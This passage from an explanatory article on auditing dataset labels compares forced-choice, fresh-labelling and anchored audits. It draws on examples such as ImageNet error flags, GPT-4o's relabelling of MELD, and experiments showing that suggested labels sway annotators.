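| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 221 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
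| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 1,902 | 221 | 115 | 23 | 99 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 630 | 1,047 | 20 | 240 | 563 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 93 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 43 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 585 | 173 | – | – | 552 |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 268 | 302 | – | – | 430 |

The tenth set, AudioSet, has no breakdown, but workers kept only 32 of its 307 flagged labels. Across the ten sets, they confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, with each set weighted equally. The rate ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet.

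In the nine sets above, the workers rejected 7,437 labels, but a majority chose the classifier's suggestion for only 3,539 of them. Majorities chose the suggestion more often than the original label in just three sets. If the workers' majorities are correct, accepting every suggestion for ImageNet without an audit would have corrected 1,428 labels and replaced 2,524 correct labels with wrong ones. Label accuracy over the 50,000 images would have fallen by about 2.2 percentage points.

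Requiring four of the five workers to choose the suggested label would reduce the 1,428 ImageNet corrections to 960, and requiring all five would reduce them to 468. Northcutt and colleagues add that even some unanimous corrections were wrong.

The text datasets raise a different problem because their labels record what the writer did, not how readers judge the text. An IMDB review counts as positive if its writer gave the film at least seven stars out of ten, even if five workers can't agree on whether the text is positive. The 552 reviews without a majority may therefore be correctly labelled but have mixed or unclear wording. Similarly, the label in 20 Newsgroups is the group where somebody posted the message, yet the audit counted 82 of 93 flagged labels as errors. For these datasets, the workers' votes are good evidence that the text doesn't convey the label, but weak evidence that the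 label is wrong under the dataset's own rule.

### Two options: GPT-4o's labels for *Friends*

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MELT*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to relabel *MELD*, the corpus of utterances from *Friends*. They first removed utterances shorter than a second and characters with uninformative names, such as "Receptionist", which left about 70% of the corpus. For each remaining utterance, they gave the model the speaker, the season and episode, and the line, and asked it to describe how the voice might sound and to choose one of the seven emotions.

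GPT-4o had no recording, and the prompt didn't include the turns before the line either. Jing and colleagues were relying on what the model had learned about a very popular series from the internet. The relabelling cost no more than $10, and it changed 46.4% of the 7,024 training labels and 47.5% of the 1,797 test labels. In the training set, the totals for each emotion moved like this:

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Neutral | Sadness | Surprise |
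|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 852 | 215 | 208 | 1,244 | 3,172 | 570 | 763 |
| GPT-4o's labels | 464 | 473 | 418 | 1,578 | 2,519 | 363 | 1,209 |

GPT-4o changed many of the anger labels to surprise and many of the sadness labels to neutral. It changed a very large number of labels overall; when people relabelled a different filtered part of *MELD* for *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 24.2% of the labels changed. Many of GPT-4o's changes may have replaced one defensible label with another, since four people who labelled 200 *MELD* utterances from scratch for *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.43.

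Jing and colleagues recruited 20 people, 11 men and 9 women, to compare the old and new labels. The participants watched video clips, saw both annotations without knowing their sources, and chose the one they thought more appropriate. Showing the video was a good decision because *MELD*'s own annotators had also worked from video, and because it let the participants hear tone of voice, which GPT-4o could only have inferred.

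Overall, the participants preferred the new labels, by more than 70% for anger and surprise. For fear and sadness, Jing and colleagues report "an opposite trend", but a few lines later they call the preferences "comparable", so the participants may have preferred the original labels clearly or only slightly. They explain that GPT-4o had mostly changed these labels to neutral and that the clips tended to be subdued. People can say ordinary words in a frightened or sad voice, so one would expect a model without the audio to do badly on these clips.

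The paper omits details that readers need to judge how strong the 70% is as evidence. It doesn't report the number of clips or how the team chose them. If the figure for anger came from 20 independent judgements, its 95% interval would run from about 48% to 85%, and with 200 it would run from about 63% to 76%. If several participants judged the same clips, the intervals would be wider. The paper gives no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell whether participants judged the same clips in the same way. It also doesn't report whether the team randomised the order of the two options.

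It is also unclear what the options looked like. GPT-4o described loudness, pitch and rhythm as well as naming an emotion, while *MELD* gives only the emotion. If the participants saw any of the extra description, they could easily have told the two sources apart.

The missing numbers matter because 47.5% of the labels changed. Suppose exactly one of the two labels is correct on every changed turn. If the new label is correct on 70% of those turns, relabelling raised the accuracy of the test set by a net 0.475 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 19 percentage points, even though it replaced a correct label with a wrong one on 14% of all turns. If the new label is correct on 55%, the net gain is less than 5 points. A team using this data would probably do better to keep the original labels for fear and sadness, or to send those turns to human annotators.

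Jing and colleagues also trained speech classifiers with each set of labels. They started from four pretrained audio models, trained each on the same *MELD* recordings, once with the old labels and once with the new ones, and tested the classifiers on four other emotion datasets. In the 16 comparisons, the new labels gave higher accuracy 15 times and the same accuracy once. On IEMOCAP, which has four emotions, the gain was between 2.5 and 3.8 points. Accuracy with the new labels was still low, between 22% and 49%.

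These results are separate evidence, because the test recordings came from other datasets and nobody checked either label on a *MELD* turn. Labels can also make better training data without being more accurate. GPT-4o's labels are spread more evenly, with 36% neutral instead of 45%. A classifier that learns to answer "neutral" less often may well score higher on a dataset such as TESS, where all seven emotions are equally common.

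### What a forced choice hides

The paper doesn't mention a "both" or "neither" option, so the participants apparently had to choose one of the two labels for every clip. The ImageNet results suggest how much this can matter. On 1,488 of the 5,440 flagged images, the majority answered "both" or "neither", or there was no majority. With only two options, each of those images would have counted for one label or the other, and the suggested label could have won anywhere from 26% to 54% of the flagged images, depending on how the workers split on those 1,488.

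An audit can avoid this problem by also asking raters to score each label separately. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues compared GPT-4's emotion labels with the original human ones on 990 short texts from three datasets. They recruited 59 raters and aimed for three judgements of each text. Each rater saw both labels in random order, without their sources, rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 7, and then had to choose one.

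People chose GPT-4's labels over the human labels in 62% of the forced-choice votes, but the gap was smaller in the accuracy ratings. They gave the human labels a score of 3 or lower, meaning more or less inaccurate, in 24.3% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4's. About three-quarters of the ratings for the human labels were at the midpoint or above, so on many texts people were choosing the better of two acceptable labels.

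Of the 59 people, 53 chose GPT-4's label more often than the human one, but people agreed much less about individual texts. When three people all felt confident about a text's emotion, they all preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, which corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.16 with votes coded by source. The study therefore gives decent evidence that people generally preferred GPT-4's labels, but very little evidence about which labels to replace.

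Scoring labels one at a time can also reveal that both sources are poor. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people and language models had marked and classified passages of text. The researchers judged these annotations without knowing their source, using categories that included "partially correct" and "undecidable". They rated only 45.3% of 108 human annotations as correct, about as good as the models' results. A forced choice would have produced a winner every time without showing that the winner was often wrong.

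### When the more convincing label is wrong

Raters who are offered "neither" may still choose a wrong label. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "tick", and the classifier suggested "scorpion". The workers chose "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. It looks much more like a scorpion than a tick, and a person who has never heard of camel spiders has no better name for it.

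Experts later reviewed 934 of the flagged ImageNet images with a similar screen. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five. The experts chose the suggested label for 17.7% of these images, while the workers had chosen it for 24.7%. The experts also answered "neither" more often, on 10.6% of images instead of 6.4%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than either option. If so, the workers' quick judgements overstated how often the suggested label was right, even though they could answer "neither".

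ISEAR, one of Niu and colleagues' datasets, is an even better test because its labels come from the writers. People in many countries described an occasion on which they had felt a particular emotion, such as anger or shame, and that emotion became the label. The evaluators had to judge how accurately each label reflected the writer's emotion. On the 124 texts where GPT-4's label differed from the writer's, GPT-4's label still received 60.7% of the votes.

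Unless many writers described the wrong emotion, most of those votes went to an incorrect label. GPT-4 often labelled the writers' anger as sadness (260 times across the dataset, against 27 the other way round), and a person who reads only a sentence or two may also find sadness more natural. The evaluators chose the emotion that the text suggested, which can differ from the one the writer felt. A benchmark could reasonably use either as the correct label, but this vote supports GPT-4's labels only if the benchmark uses the emotion that the text suggests.

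This format may particularly disadvantage the label "neutral" in dialogue. In *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2026) ran a side-by-side test on turns from DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday English conversations. The test used the same format as the *Friends* study, but compared the labels of two classifiers rather than an old label with a new one. Three experts in computational linguistics saw each turn with up to three earlier ones and chose between two emotion labels, shown in random order, with no "neither" option.

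The experts preferred the label from Pereira and colleagues' new classifier, which was designed to output "neutral" less often, on 59% of the 69 turns where the two labels differed. The team takes this as evidence that the new classifier's labels are closer to human perception. With so few turns, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 70%, so an even split is still plausible. The instructions also asked the experts to choose "the emotion that best describes the speaker's feeling", which may have discouraged them from choosing "neutral" if they didn't consider it an emotion.

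The team reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 and considers it very high for such difficult turns. It doesn't explain how it coded the votes. If it coded them by emotion name, the two-option format inflated kappa, as described earlier. For example, if the options on every turn were "neutral" and one of the other six emotions, with those six appearing equally often, experts who chose by tossing a coin would have had a kappa of 0.29.

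In the *Friends* results, raters liked GPT-4o's labels when it had changed anger to another strong emotion, and liked them less when it had changed fear or sadness to neutral. The model may have missed quiet fear and sadness, but raters who are reluctant to choose "neutral" would produce the same result. Control items could separate the two explanations. If raters also reject "neutral" on turns that are known to be flat, such as somebody reading out a phone number, the problem lies with the raters or the instructions.

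### Which disagreements the raters see

An audit of only the largest disagreements between two sets of labels will usually give a striking result. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three of the co-authors compared two scores for how much empathy an essay expressed, one from crowd workers and one from a language model, without knowing which was which. The team had picked the 20 essays on which the scores were furthest apart, and the raters chose the model's score for 18 of them.

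This result would be very unlikely if both scores were equally good on those essays (p = 0.0004). But a very large gap often means that one of the scores is badly wrong, for example because a crowd worker clicked through without reading. The result suggests that the model's score is usually the better one when the two are far apart. It doesn't show how the model would do on the many essays where the scores differ only slightly. As in panel C, a clear win came with a negative Fleiss' kappa (−0.12, with votes coded by source), and only eight of the 20 verdicts were unanimous.

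In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) labelled thousands of work tasks by how much AI could speed them up, and their labels often differed from those of an established benchmark. Four people and three language models judged some of these disagreements, with the two labels in random order and no indication of the source. The blinding was sound, but the team had chosen tasks that were easy to understand and on which its own label had "a visible advantage". They conclude that the sample favoured their labels "by construction", and they leave the outcome out of their evidence.

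Mouchel and colleagues found a second fault that blinding couldn't have fixed. The label representing the benchmark was a rounded average of its published scores for several occupations, not the task's actual benchmark label. The two correlate at only 0.63, so the judges were often comparing the new label with one the task didn't have in the benchmark. For a sound comparison, the researchers would draw contested tasks at random, use the benchmark's actual labels, show each pair in both orders and hire annotators who know the occupations.

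Random sampling is easy once a team has a list of the changes. For *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with AI agents, a program had rewritten 536 of the simulated user's turns, and the team drew 120 of them at random for a blinded comparison with the originals. The team fixed the criteria in advance and ruled out length as a reason for preferring a turn. This audit compared the wording of turns instead of their labels and offered no tie option, but a team with 536 changed labels could draw its sample the same way.

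Even when disagreements are sampled at random, the sample depends on how disagreement is defined. Niu and colleagues dropped a text only if GPT-4 and the human annotators had given exactly the same answer. In ISEAR, where each text has one label, this removed about three-quarters of the texts. In a set of tweets that could have several labels each, it removed only a tenth, because "joy" and "joy and love" counted as a disagreement. A rater who chose GPT-4's answer for such a tweet may have done so only because it was a little more complete.

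Northcutt and colleagues also estimated how many label errors their program had missed on ImageNet. Their experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class, and found label errors in 16% of them. About 89% of all the images were unflagged, so errors at that rate would raise the total from 6% to around 20%. The program had flagged the images most likely to be wrong, but most of the wrong labels were among the images it had not flagged.

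## Audits in which raters label the turn afresh

Raters who label a turn afresh see the dialogue and the full list of categories but neither existing label. The researchers then compare each existing set of labels with the raters' answers.

Suppose five raters label the 150 changed turns from Tom's benchmark in this way. The majority chooses the revised label on 68 turns, the original label on 34 and a third emotion on 21, and there is no majority on the other 27. The gain on the audited turns is (68 − 34)/150, or 23 percentage points. McNemar's test works as before, with 68 fixes and 34 breaks (p < 0.001). The revised labels had a wider lead in the side-by-side audit, 96 to 31, probably because some raters picked the less wrong of two wrong labels.

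A convincing wrong label can't sway raters who never see it. If another team later relabels the benchmark, it can also compare its labels with the same votes, whereas a vote between only joy and sadness is of little use once somebody proposes surprise. However, raters agree less often when they have seven options, so more turns end without a verdict. They may also understand the categories differently from the people who made the benchmark, and the difference will look like errors in the labels.

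### Four emotion datasets, with the original label as a fifth rater

In September 2026, *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* reported an audit of 200 turns from each of four datasets. Four new annotators gave each turn one emotion from the dataset's own list. The researchers counted the original label as a fifth annotation and averaged Cohen's kappa over all ten pairs of annotations. The mean kappa was 0.43 for MELD, 0.14 for EmoryNLP, 0.29 for DailyDialog and 0.27 for IEMOCAP. Agreement was strong on only 35% of turns, and most of those were neutral.

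These kappas depend on more than how clearly people express emotion. EmoryNLP and MELD both consist of lines from *Friends*, yet their kappas are far apart. MELD's annotators had audio or video, and EmoryNLP's emotion labels include "peaceful" and "powerful", which are hard to recognise in a line of sitcom dialogue.

Including the original label makes the averages difficult to use as an audit. Of the ten pairs, six compare new annotators with each other and four compare a new annotator with the original label. Very different results can have the same mean, as these invented figures show:

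| | New annotators with each other (6 pairs) | New annotators with the original label (4 pairs) | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original labels are the outlier | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| The original labels fit in better than the annotators do | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The first row would suggest that many of the original labels are wrong. The second would suggest that they are better than one person's judgement, which is quite possible for *MELD* because its labels are majority votes.

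Those majorities were often narrow, though. The three people who labelled *MELD* had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, coincidentally the same figure, but all three chose different emotions on at most 89 of about 13,800 utterances. Together, these results imply that roughly 60% of the labels rest on two votes out of three. A fresh annotator who disagrees with such a label may be agreeing with the person who was outvoted.

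Counting the original label as a fifth annotation also hides whether the new annotators agreed with it on a given turn. If the original label is joy and all four new annotators choose sadness, four of the five annotations match. Four also match if three new annotators choose joy and one chooses sadness. The first result is strong evidence against the original label and the second supports it, but the study puts both in the same agreement group.

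Counting the original label as a vote in an audit of a relabelled benchmark would bias the result towards that label. If four new raters split two to two between joy and sadness, an original label of joy would win by three to two. It is better to report agreement among the new raters first, and then how often the original and revised labels each match theirs. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* leaves its full protocol to supplementary materials, so it is unclear whether its annotators could see the original labels.

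### Physicians who had helped to build the benchmark

In one medical audit, the raters agreed more closely with the benchmark's labels than with each other. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark, which contains 50 clinical dilemmas, for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* One type of dilemma is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each case has two possible recommendations, and eight labels record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards four values: patient autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and fairness. A language model drafted the labels, one physician could edit them, and a second approved or rejected the case.

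Eight physicians later labelled the cases without seeing the benchmark's labels or one another's. Two physicians labelled each of 43 cases, and three labelled each of the other seven. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 59.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.527, but their labels matched the benchmark's 70% of the time. Counting the benchmark as an additional rater raised alpha to 0.620, as expected, since two of the three pairs in a two-physician case then include the benchmark.

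The labels may match so well because they are accurate. Suppose the labels were all correct and each physician was right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes split evenly between the two wrong answers. Two physicians would then agree 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²/2), not far from the observed 59.0%.

But these physicians had all helped to build or approve the benchmark. They had learned how the project applied the four values, and they may have remembered some of the cases. Hiding the labels couldn't remove that knowledge, which would make them match the benchmark more often than outsiders would. Only a test with physicians from outside the project could show how much of the 70% is due to that knowledge.

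In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't, so they mostly disagreed about whether a recommendation affected a value at all. In the other 17%, one physician thought the recommendation promoted the value and the other thought it violated it. A clearer definition of "neutral" might therefore remove much of the disagreement.

### A blind audit of the difficult cases

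The annotators in *They Are Not the Same* judged pairs of turns from IEMOCAP. One turn in each pair expresses an emotion, and the annotators judged how the other relates to it. The original labels recorded only whether the other turn caused the emotion. The revised labels add a context category for turns that help explain the emotion without triggering it. If a customer is furious about a returned package, the package is the cause and earlier unresolved complaints are context.

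Three annotators judged 330 pairs without seeing the original label, the revised label or the language model's draft. All three agreed on 245 pairs, two agreed on 78, and all three differed on 7. Raw agreement was 82.1% and the mean pairwise kappa was 0.732. Of the 85 pairs without full agreement, 52 involved a choice between cause and context, which suggests that this distinction is the hardest.

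The published kappa of 0.732 can't be applied to the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases and took 110 pairs from each category of the revised labels. With three equally common categories, chance agreement is about one-third, so the raw agreement of 0.821 gives a kappa of (0.821 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.732. In the full dataset of 86,075 pairs, about 85% are unrelated, 10% are causes and 5% are context. Weighting the agreement in each category by its true frequency would raise raw agreement to about 88% but roughly double chance agreement, so kappa would fall to around 0.6. Typical unrelated pairs are probably easier than those in the sample, which would push kappa back up.

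About 82% of the revised labels are "unrelated" by default, because neither the language model nor a reviewer had marked the pair as anything else. A sample of difficult cases provides little evidence of how many causes are among these pairs. Comparing the two sets of labels would also require counting how often each matched the annotators' labels.

### Corrected errors and changed rules

The new category also makes it harder to say what counts as a correction. Of the pairs relabelled as context, 805 had been labelled as causes and 3,541 had not. The 805 original labels were mistakes if the original rule covered only direct triggers. The other 3,541 were already correct, because context isn't a cause, and changed only because the researchers wanted to record something else.

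In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) relabelled 227 turns from four benchmarks that record whether a source document supports what an assistant says. A language model split the turns into separate claims, about four per turn. Three linguistics students corrected the lists of claims and labelled every claim, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.832. The students saw the conversation, the document and the claims, but no existing label. A turn counted as verifiable only if all its claims did. The researchers sorted their changes to the existing labels by reason.

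The students' consensus departed from the original label on 60 turns, or 26.4%. Nearly all the changes went in one direction. The original annotators had called 82 turns verifiable, and the students upheld only 30 of them. One of the researchers then went through the 60 turns and found these reasons:

| Reason for the difference | Turns |
|---|---|
| The turn contains an unsupported or contradicted claim | 34 |
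| The turn contains an opinion, a personal statement or an expression of uncertainty | 18 |
| Earlier turns in the dialogue make the turn verifiable | 6 |
| The text is garbled | 2 |

The 34 turns in the first row, more than half of the total, look like ordinary errors. Whether the turns in the next two rows are errors depends on which claims the rule covers. In one conversation, a speaker claims to be an engineer and adds that modern accounting dates from 1494. The document confirms the date but doesn't mention the speaker's job. The turn passes if the rule covers only facts about the topic, but fails if it covers every claim. Lewis and colleagues count the 18 turns as errors because anything without support counts as unverifiable in the benchmarks. The original annotators may well have assumed that personal remarks were exempt.

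Even the 34 may include some false alarms, because judging a turn claim by claim is stricter than judging it as a whole. If the students' consensus wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, about 11% of faultless turns with four claims would fail (1 − 0.97⁴). Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions and task framing may explain some of the difference. They also chose 40 of their 140 conversations because a model had detected a contradiction or a refusal to answer, so 26.4% isn't an estimate for the four benchmarks.

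Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, changed the rules openly. They work at Duolingo, a language-learning company that labels short sentences so that its cartoon characters only say things that suit them. The labels record whether a sentence implies, for example, that the speaker is a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The old definitions were brief, and annotators in different languages had interpreted them differently. The team wrote more detailed guidelines, and one annotator for each of eleven languages relabelled a sample. This is the kappa between the old and new labels:

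| Attribute of the speaker | Kappa between old and new labels |
|---|---|
| Elderly | 0.80 |
| Meat-eater | 0.78 |
| Vegetarian | 0.56 |
| Parent | 0.45 |
| Adult | 0.36 |
| Serious | 0.33 |
| Male | 0.23 |
| Female | 0.17 |
| Child | 0.12 |

The labels for children changed far more than those for elderly speakers and meat-eaters, which stayed almost the same. For "male", kappa was 1.00 in Italian and 0.91 in Japanese, but only 0.03 in English. Much of the change in the gender labels depended on whether mentioning a wife was taken to show that the speaker is a man. Under the new guidelines, "My wife is smart" identifies the speaker as an adult but not as male. The old definition required the speaker to "self-identify" as male, which leaves unclear whether such a sentence counts, so choosing "male" was hardly a careless mistake.

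Kappa here measures how much the labels changed, so a low value doesn't show which set is better. The values are lower than they would be for the whole collection, because the team oversampled sentences on which a model had disagreed with the old label. Only one person relabelled each language, with a senior colleague checking some of the results, so nobody knows how consistently two people would apply the new guidelines.

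Some apparent corrections depend on the new guidelines too. Gao and colleagues cite the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a line the original annotators overlooked. It now counts as something a vegetarian would say. But a meat-eater ordering for a friend might also say it, and the original annotators may have thought of that.

### When the old label answers another question

The clearest case of a changed rule comes from speech. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, collected pauses from Tamil telephone calls to train voice assistants to recognise when a caller has finished. A program produced the first labels. It usually marked a turn as complete if the other person spoke next, and marked it as incomplete if the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript.

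A listener then heard 197 clips once each, without any label, and judged whether the speaker had finished. The listener agreed with 95.9% of the "complete" labels but only 44.4% of the "incomplete" ones, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The listener judged whether the sentence was complete, while the program had estimated whether the speaker meant to continue. For example, a caller who says "I've paid the bill", pauses, and then asks when the parcel will arrive has finished a sentence without giving up the turn. The 44.4% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the two questions have the same answer, and is not the accuracy of the old labels under their own rule.

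Santhoshkumar adopted the listener's question because the open model the project built on had been trained to answer it. Seven language models that can process audio labelled the same 197 clips, and the chosen model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, matched the listener's labels on 97.5% of them. It then relabelled the whole collection for less than seven dollars, changing 53% of the labels on pauses inside a transcript segment.

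The 97.5% is slightly generous. All seven models disagreed with the listener on three clips, so Santhoshkumar listened to those clips again and changed the verdicts to match the models. With the original verdicts, the match would be 189 of 197, or 95.9%. The changes may be right, but reviewing clips because the models disagreed with the listener can only raise the measured agreement. The check also relies on one person listening to isolated clips.

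The new labels may not suit a voice assistant better. The same speaker went on talking after the pauses whose labels changed from incomplete to complete. An assistant that relied on the new label and replied at once could easily talk over the caller, which Santhoshkumar considers the worse kind of mistake.

A team can separate errors from changes of rule by having raters judge a sample of the changed labels under both rules. An original label was an error if it fails under the old rule, but if it fails only under the new rule, it was correct when it was assigned. If Tom's benchmark used to record the emotion in a speaker's words and now records the feeling behind them, the original label "joy" fails only under the new rule. Replacing it may make the benchmark more useful but doesn't correct an error, and models' scores on the two versions are no longer comparable.

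### Turns with several defensible answers

A clearer rule won't settle every turn. Suppose that three of the five fresh raters label Tom's reply as sadness, one as joy and one as surprise, and that all of them have good reasons. Researchers disagree about what a benchmark should do with such a turn. It can keep the majority's label, store all the votes, or accept any label that seems plausible. The choice decides how much the relabelling appears to have achieved:

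| Treatment of Tom's turn | Credit for the original label, joy | Credit for the revised label, sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's label | 0 | 1 |
| Store the votes and give credit by share | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Accept any label that a rater chose | 1 | 1 |

The case for a single label rests partly on Duolingo's need to decide whether a character can say a sentence, since a spread of votes would only postpone that decision. Much disagreement also comes from gaps in the rules. When annotators at Duolingo flagged borderline sentences, the team discussed them and wrote down how to treat past habits ("I was vegetarian 10 years ago"), questions and fragments. The same rules now serve as instructions for a language model, which has cut labelling time from about two weeks to roughly three hours, according to Gao and colleagues.

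A firm rule can make annotators consistent without making the answer less arbitrary. One set of guidelines, for example, counts going fishing as a sign that somebody eats meat. Annotators can easily apply that rule, but a vegetarian might still go fishing. When a team relies on a majority vote instead of a more detailed rule, the single label doesn't show how close the vote was, as with the many two-to-one labels in *MELD*.

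Storing every vote preserves how the raters split. Chandak and colleagues asked a separate panel of 25 physicians to choose between two recommendations in each of their 50 dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. A benchmark that recorded only the winning option would count up to half of these physicians as wrong on a case where both recommendations were designed to be medically reasonable.

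Storing the physicians' individual votes, rather than one label per case, also let the researchers test whether language models' answers varied more on the cases that divided the physicians. They put each case to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and their answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others (average correlation −0.005).

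Votes are expensive, and small panels give only rough estimates. If three of five raters choose sadness, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would choose it runs from 23% to 88%. With 15 votes out of 25, the interval is still 41% to 77%. The votes also mix mistakes with legitimate differences. A single vote for surprise might come from a thoughtful rater or from someone who clicked the wrong box, and the stored distribution would be the same either way.

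Accepting any plausible label is meant to be fair to the models, since a model that answers joy hasn't misunderstood a turn that people can reasonably call joy or sadness. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* therefore gave credit for any emotion that appeared among the five annotations. On EmoryNLP, eight models scored between 74% and 93% this way. When the study tested four models against the single original labels, their weighted F1, a related measure of correct answers, was 0.32 to 0.39. The two tests used different turns and not quite the same models, but the more lenient rule probably explains most of the gap.

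The study offers some evidence that the disagreements aren't just due to carelessness. The researchers recorded features such as whether the speaker's intention was clear and whether the turn contained an emotional word, and used them to predict how well the annotators had agreed. The predictions were right 84% of the time for MELD and 58% for EmoryNLP, but the researchers tested them on only about 25 turns from each dataset, so these figures are very imprecise.

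Accepting every label that any rater chose is too lenient. If the five annotations of a turn include three different emotions, a model that guesses at random among seven emotions will be right 43% of the time. Each additional rater can add an acceptable answer but never remove one, so the benchmark becomes easier as the panel grows. Requiring two votes for a label would prevent one rater's mistake from making a wrong answer acceptable. Another remedy is to ask raters about each emotion separately, since someone who chose sadness might also accept joy. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* tried this with language models as judges. The models' kappa with the human annotations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, which is too low for them to replace human raters.

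Storing the votes seems the best default, because anyone can later derive a majority label or a list of acceptable labels from them, but can't recover them from a single label. An audit can then report its result under more than one rule. In the example at the start of this section, the revised label matched the majority on 68 turns and the original on 34. Suppose that 24 of those 68 majorities were three to two over the original label, and 14 of the 34 were three to two over the revised one. If any label with at least two votes is acceptable, both labels count as correct on those 38 turns. If the remaining turns favour neither label overall, the gain falls from 23 percentage points to (44 − 20)/150, or 16 points.

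## What changes when raters can see a label or guess its source

Labelling from scratch is slow, so many teams show raters an existing label and ask whether it is right. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. If a rater sees "sadness" on the sheet for Tom's turn and has to answer yes or no, they may accept it as close enough even if they would have chosen "surprise" unprompted. In a side-by-side audit, the two visible labels anchor raters towards different answers, and the bigger danger is that raters work out which label is new.

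### Agreement after raters have seen the answer

*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement before and after raters saw the reference labels. The corpus contains chats in which small groups solve chess puzzles. Three labels on each turn record what the speaker is doing (such as proposing a move), whether the speaker hedges, and whether an AI assistant could usefully do the same thing. Twelve trainees labelled the same 34 turns unaided, then saw the reference labels and revised their answers. The team later collected a second, independent set of labels for 12 dialogues from the finished corpus.

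| Cohen's kappa with the existing labels | Trainees, unaided | Trainees, after seeing the reference | Independent relabelling of 12 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker is doing | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Whether the speaker hedges | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Usefulness for an assistant | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |
| Mean | 0.494 | 0.884 | 0.749 |

Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the 0.884 as agreement between independent raters, since the trainees could see the reference answers. The last column is better evidence of how well people can apply the scheme. The rule for hedging is almost mechanical (look for "maybe" or "I think"), and agreement on it stayed high without the reference. Rating usefulness takes more judgement, and the independent kappa for it was 0.23 lower than the trainees' revised kappa. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different dialogues,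 but some of the trainees' improvement probably came from copying the reference.

An audit team could easily bias its raters while training them. If it used the revised labels as the correct answers, the raters would learn the relabellers' habits and then favour the revised labels for that reason. Training examples should be labelled by people who worked on neither the original nor the revised labels.

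The usual argument for visible labels is that they save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), Langner, Eliasz and colleagues had a language model label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as irony. Two annotators checked the model's labels on 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. The team then had the annotators label texts without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to visible labels for another 160 texts.

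The small fall is weak evidence that the visible labels had no effect, because the same two people had just learned from 40 texts which labels the model favours. In the published results, each annotator also agreed slightly more with the model (0.818 and 0.803, on a measure of agreement about which labels apply) than with the other annotator (0.791). This could be because the model is good or because both annotators started from its answers. Showing the labels to save time may be reasonable when producing training data, but in an audit of 150 turns, independent judgements are worth spending 50% more time.

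### Experiments with suggested labels

Measuring anchoring properly requires a comparison group that never sees the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers supplied more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied. One group worked unaided, while the others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Five people judged each excerpt in each condition.

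| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's weighted F1 against the majority's themes | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

Roughly half of the suggested themes that a majority of workers approved would not have won a majority if they hadn't been suggested. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this.

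Each model scored higher against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. When workers saw themes from another model, Llama 3.1, Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79, even though the two models' own labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62. The same excerpts therefore produced two sets of human-approved labels, each favouring a different model. An audit that shows raters only the revised labels has the same problem, and its raters would probably have approved another model's revisions too.

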